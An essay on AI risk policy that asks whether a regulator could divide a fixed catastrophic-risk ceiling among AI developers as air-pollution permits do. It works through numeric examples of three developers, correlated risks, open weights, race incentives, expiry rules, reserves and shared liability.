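*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) defines risk tolerance as the total risk that society will accept from AI systems. It cites aviation, where the US regulator, not the companies, limits catastrophic failures to fewer than one per billion flight hours. No regulator has set such a figure for AI, so the paper asks each developer to set its own. If every developer chose the same figure, the total allowed risk would grow with the number of developers.

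Few developers have set a risk limit even for themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave all twelve companies it assessed less than 25 percent for defining a risk tolerance. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) points out that the companies' thresholds measure what a model can do rather than how much risk it creates.

Several other proposals borrow part of the idea:

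- Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Tiers*, observe that society accepts risk from all AI companies collectively, and that it is hard to tell how much each contributes. Their "risk budget", however, is for a single system. The company chooses whichever safeguards bring that system's risk down to an acceptable level.
- *CENTRY* (2026) divides a risk budget among the datasets, hardware and models inside one AI system.
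- *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) would give companies tradable allowances, but for the computing they use to serve consumers. The aim is efficiency.
- *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites the PSD programme itself, but only as an example of how a threshold can determine which companies a law covers.

The proposal closest to a divided limit is in *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. It suggests that the US government could cap the existential risk each company creates at, for example, 1 percent a month. In the group's illustrative scenario, three companies going at full speed would take 18 months to get from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything. The chance that AI irreversibly takes over in this scenario is 75 percent without the cap and about 40 percent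 with it. The group derived the monthly figure by spreading the 40 percent over the three companies, which comes to roughly 1 percent a month each.

This is an equal split, so no company gets a larger share by arriving first, but the total risk still depends on the number of companies and the length of the period. At 1 percent a month each, three companies reach about 42 percent in 18 months. Five companies would reach about 60 percent, and so would three if the slowdown stretched the period to 30 months. To hold five companies to 40 percent over 18 months, the government would have to lower each company's monthly cap to about 0.6 percent, which would take away part of the original three companies' shares.

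A monthly cap also limits total risk only loosely, as the economist Li Gan (2026) shows in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. In Gan's scenario, a company that stayed exactly at a ceiling of 4.9 percent a month for 30 months would have a 77 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The policies Gan simulated to meet this ceiling had a total risk of only 2 to 8 percent, because the monthly risk was below the ceiling most of the time. Gan notes that a budget for the whole period would limit total risk directly.

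### Three developers under one ceiling

Suppose a regulator sets a ceiling of 10 in 100,000 on the chance that AI causes a catastrophe in any one year. That is stricter for AI than it may sound, but lax compared with natural risks. In a Future of Life Institute interview about his book *The Precipice*, Toby Ord argued that natural extinction risks must be below about 1 in 1,000 per century, and his best guess was 1 in 10,000. By that guess, the ceiling allows AI to create as much risk in a year as nature does in a century, if the catastrophe is extinction.

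Developers A, B and C each want to release a model. The models would add 5, 3 and 4 in 100,000 to the yearly risk, a total of 12. For now, we assume that the regulator knows these figures exactly and can add them.

| Developer | Risk it would add | Running total, A-B-C order | Running total, C-B-A order | Allowed if all three scale down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 12, refused | 4.17 |
| B | 3 | 8 | 7 | 2.50 |
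| C | 4 | 12, refused | 4 | 3.33 |
| Total after decisions | | 8 | 7 | 10 |

All values are yearly risks, in units of 1 in 100,000. If the developers apply in the order A, B, C, the regulator accepts A and B, refuses C and leaves 2 units unused. If they apply in the order C, B, A, it accepts C and B, refuses A and leaves 3 unused. Any two of the developers fit under the ceiling together, but all three do not, so the regulator always refuses the last to apply. In the first case, it refuses C even though C's model is safer than A's.

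The last developer can also try to cut its risk to fit. Whichever developer is last has to remove 2, which is 40 percent of A's risk, 50 percent of C's and 67 percent of B's. B, the safest of the three, would therefore have to make the largest percentage cut if it arrived last.

All three developers can release if each cuts its planned risk by a sixth, to 10/12 of the original. But a developer can't turn a model down by a sixth the way a power plant can cut its hours. It has to add safeguards, and somebody has to estimate their effect. Caputo and colleagues give an invented example of a safeguard that costs $500,000 and makes dangerous help 10 percent harder to extract. If risk also fell by 10 percent, one safeguard would not achieve the required cut of about 17 percent, but two that worked independently would, because together they would cut the risk by 19 percent.

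The regulator would also have to decide how long a share lasts. Gan separates the danger of having a model in use, which builds up every month, from the danger of training a stronger model, which comes with each advance. Suppose 2 of A's 5 come from training. In the second year A uses only 3 and B still uses 3, so C's 4 fits exactly and C can enter the market a year late. But if A starts training a successor before C applies again, A takes the room back.

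### When risks do not simply add up

If the three risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is:

total risk = 1 − (1 − risk from A) × (1 − risk from B) × (1 − risk from C)

With the figures above, the formula gives 11.9995 in 100,000, so adding the risks to get 12 is accurate enough. Adding is too inaccurate when the risks are large. For example, risks of 50, 30 and 40 percent add up to an impossible 120 percent, while the formula gives 79 percent.

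*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula for an attacker who can enter a computer network either by deceiving an employee or by exploiting a software flaw. They acknowledge that their model leaves out correlation between the stages of an attack. If several developers share an allowance, correlation could determine which of them fit within it.

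Suppose A, B and C all rely on the same safety method, and a flaw in it accounts for 2 in 100,000 of each developer's risk. If the flaw would cause a single catastrophe involving all three, the regulator should count it once. The flaw then adds 2 to the total, and the separate risks of A, B and C add 3, 1 and 2. That makes 8 in 100,000, so all three fit under the ceiling. If the risks overlapped completely, the total would be 5, the same as A's alone.

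As with Alpha and Beta, the amount a developer adds then depends on when it arrives. A adds 5 if it comes first but only 3 if it comes last. A power plant, by contrast, adds the same amount of sulphur dioxide at any one place and time whether it was first or fifth.

Shared causes can also push the total above 12. If the regulator assessed each developer in isolation, but competition then led all three to shorten their testing, raising each one's risk by a quarter, the total would be 15. Caputo and colleagues warn that different companies' systems might also interact to cause unforeseen harms.

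### What carries over from air pollution

Scarcity could be a bigger problem for AI than it has been for clean air, where increments have seldom held back growth. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), experts judged that 18 of 24 areas of AI risk each had at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. A 10 percent chance over five years is about 2,100 in 100,000 a year, roughly 200 times the example's ceiling. The AI Futures Project's cap of 1 percent a month would let one company create a risk more than 1,000 times the ceiling. The sources' definitions of catastrophe differ, but if their figures are even roughly right, the allowance would be full before anyone applied. The regulator would have to raise the ceiling or refuse everyone, regardless of when they applied.

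As with PSD, timing would also matter for an AI allowance, including in deciding which models belong to the baseline. If the regulator treated models released before a start date as part of the baseline, as PSD does with many old plants, existing developers could keep those models without using any of the allowance. If A released its model just before that date, B and C would fit within the allowance with 3 to spare, but the actual risk would be 12.

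Estimates would be at least as disputed as they were in North Dakota, where the state accepted its model if the results came within a factor of two of the measurements. Anterola and colleagues use $500 billion for the yearly cost of cybercrime, with a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They found the evidence on biological risks too thin to support any numerical threshold. Developers also measure the risk they add from different starting points, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), so a regulator could not just add up the companies' own figures.

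The AI Futures Project would have several outside assessors estimate each company's risk and take a weighted average. The choice of average could decide whether a company's application succeeds. If three equally weighted assessors put C's risk at 1, 2 and 9, the mean is 4, which is more than the 2 left after A and B. If the median were used instead, C's risk would be 2 and would fit exactly.

Caputo and colleagues recommend safety buffers to allow for such errors. Buffers would make the ceiling more reliable but leave less of the allowance to share. If the regulator counted every developer at twice its estimated risk, A would use all 10, leaving nothing for B or C. Adding buffers while still allocating in order of arrival would therefore strengthen the incumbency effect.

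### Where the comparison fails

Air regulators can measure sulphur dioxide, or model it from known emissions and check the result against a monitor, but no instrument measures the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. If the risk were at the ceiling of 10 in 100,000 a year, the chance of ten years without a catastrophe would be 99.9 percent, and if the risk were ten times as high, it would still be 99 percent. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore be almost no evidence of whether developers were keeping to the allowance. Cyberattacks are a partial exception, because Caputo and colleagues expect minor AI-assisted attacks to appear before major ones, and many victims will report them.

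Air pollution is also more local. A company that finds the increment full in one valley may be able to build in another. An AI catastrophe could affect people everywhere, so a developer that moved its offices would not free any of the allowance, and might only put itself beyond the regulator's reach. Foreign developers would then be like the drivers and householders who use up increment without needing a permit. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if US companies halted, so a purely American allowance could hold down the world's total risk for only a limited time.

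When a power plant closes, its pollution stops and the next applicant can use the room it leaves. Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can recall the copies, and the model's share of the allowance may grow. Anterola and colleagues note that open weights can create more exposure than public access through the developer's service, because users can retrain the model and remove its safeguards. Caputo and colleagues add that new tools can make a model more dangerous years after its release. Suppose A publishes its weights and the risk from its model later rises from 5 to 8. Adding B's 3 brings the total to 11, which is above the ceiling even though nobody new has applied. If A were a power plant under PSD, the state could order it to cut its emissions. A can do little about weights it has already published, so B might have to withdraw its model instead.

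A late developer may also be much safer than an early one, because safety research continues. Later power plants are often cleaner too, but the change could be faster in AI. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses a scenario in which a year of safety research at the usual level cuts the danger of every later model to about 36 percent of what it would have been. At that rate, if C's model would add 4 today, it would add about 1.4 after a year's wait and fit into the 2 that A and B left unused. The 36 percent is an assumption fitted to the AI Futures Project's scenario, and nobody has measured how productive safety research is. But if safety knowledge improves at anything like that rate, filling the allowance in order of arrival gives most of it to the models that developers built when they knew least about safety.

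C might also lower its rivals' risk by drawing users away from their models. If this reduced A's risk from 5 to 3, all three would fit under the ceiling. The gas plants near Theodore Roosevelt National Park offered a similar benefit by reducing flaring at the wells, but officials there could count the tons of pollution avoided. An AI regulator would have to predict which users would switch, and whether the dangerous ones would be among them.

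### Would a fixed allowance speed up the race?

A developer that expects the allowance to run out has a reason to hurry, as in the two-company example of the race for a permit. The incentive could be far stronger in AI, because a developer that arrives after a global allowance is used up may be unable to enter the market at all, while a late power company may only have to pay for better controls or another site.

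The opposing argument is that a full allowance keeps out further competitors, which could slow the companies that already hold part of it. Gan's model, in which AI companies compete for a commercial prize and a catastrophe at any one destroys the value of all of them, supports this. Each company counts only part of the danger its own speed adds. With the model fitted to the AI Futures Project's scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 53 percent with two companies, 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four or five. Keeping out the third company would reduce the risk by 22 percentage points if nothing else changed.

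But a queue would also change the reward for speed. In Gan's model, a company accepts another month of delay only if the delay reduces the danger by more than a certain hurdle:

hurdle = N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

Here N is the number of companies and r is the monthly discount rate, 0.25 percent. κ measures how strongly the chance of winning the prize depends on arriving early, and π is the prize's share of everything the companies stand to gain. The companies race faster when the hurdle is higher.

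| Companies | Advantage of arriving early (κ) | Prize share (π) | Hurdle per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.075 | 0.5 | 8.3% |
| 2 | 0.075 | 0.6 | 5.0% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.6 | 9.5% |

The first two rows are Gan's results, and the last applies the same formula with κ doubled. If the allowance cut the number of companies from three to two but doubled the advantage of arriving early, those two would race harder than three do without an allowance. The benefit of having fewer companies disappears once κ reaches about 1.7 times Gan's value. A one-year lead would then multiply a company's odds against a rival by nearly 5, compared with 2.5 at Gan's value.

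Gan did not model an allowance, so the formula gives only a rough idea of its effect. Still, a rival shut out by a full allowance has no chance of winning, which gives the early companies a bigger advantage than odds of 5 to 1. Filling the allowance in order of arrival would therefore probably speed up the race until the places were taken, and might slow it down afterwards. The early harm would outweigh the later benefit if developers know least about safety during the rush. A regulator that wanted fewer competitors could choose them in some other way and get any later slowdown without the rush.

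It could also limit speed directly. In Gan's model, holding three companies to the same rule on how much computing they use for research would lengthen the 18 months to 69 and reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 6 percent, without keeping anyone out.

Companies might also slow down without a rule. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) studied two firms that share the risk of a disaster. They found that a high enough risk rules out perpetual racing, while a low risk leads to it. They also found that holding back is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities until release. An allowance that covered only released models would not solve that problem, so a regulator would also need to see what developers have built internally.

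### Expiry, reserves and safety performance

A regulator could make shares expire. The simplest rule would take back a share if the developer had not started training within a set time, much like the 18-month rule for PSD permits. The regulator would need to know whether training had begun. Gan notes that authorities can detect large computing facilities and tell training apart from serving customers, so this is feasible. The regulator would also need a clear test for extensions, or a developer could hold an idle share for years, as Two Elk did.

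Shares in use could expire too. A might have to reapply every year and show that its model still adds only 5. The regulator would then need an up-to-date estimate of the model's risk that accounts for new ways of misusing it, and would need to know whether anyone had stolen a copy. The risk from published weights would continue after the permission expired. If existing developers got first claim on renewal, they would keep most of their advantage.

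A reserve would protect developers that are not ready to apply. Suppose no developer may use more than a third of the ceiling, or 3.33. A would have to cut its risk by 1.67 and C by 0.67, while B could go ahead unchanged. The total would be 9.67 in any order, so none of the three would gain by hurrying. But only 0.33 would be left for a fourth developer. To choose the fraction well, the regulator would have to know roughly how many developers will apply and how far each can reduce its risk. It would also have to know which companies share an owner, since one owner could otherwise collect several shares through subsidiaries.

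Reallocation by safety performance would deal most directly with the unfairness to C. If the three models were equally useful, the regulator could give the room to B and C, for a total of 7, and tell A to improve. But this option requires the most knowledge. If estimates are reliable only to within a factor of two, A's true risk could be from 2.5 to 10 and C's from 2 to 8, so the regulator could not be confident that C is safer. Anterola and colleagues propose a shared measurement procedure that would at least make companies' figures comparable. Auctions and offsets would also need an agreed unit of risk, so that companies knew what they were trading.

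If the models were not equally useful, the regulator would also have to weigh their benefits, which Caputo and colleagues think may be even harder to measure than the risks. Developers would have a reason to conceal accidents and near misses that could make them lose their share, so the regulator would need inspectors with access to internal records.

Discretion could also be abused politically. The AI Futures Project warns that a government could use risk assessments to punish a company it dislikes, and that nobody could prove an assessor's judgement was biased. Order of arrival leaves less room for such favouritism. Sharing the decision among several bodies might also reduce the danger. In the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), the 166 participating experts generally agreed that neither AI companies nor governments should set thresholds alone.

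Shared liability would avoid dividing the allowance. Under a scheme that Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes, each company would bear part of the cost of a catastrophe that a rival caused. A would then gain by giving B and C its best safety methods, whereas under order of arrival it would gain by keeping them out. The regulator would not have to estimate each company's risk in advance, but a court would have to assign the costs afterwards. That could work for a large cyberattack, but not for a catastrophe that bankrupted every liable company or left nobody to bring a claim.
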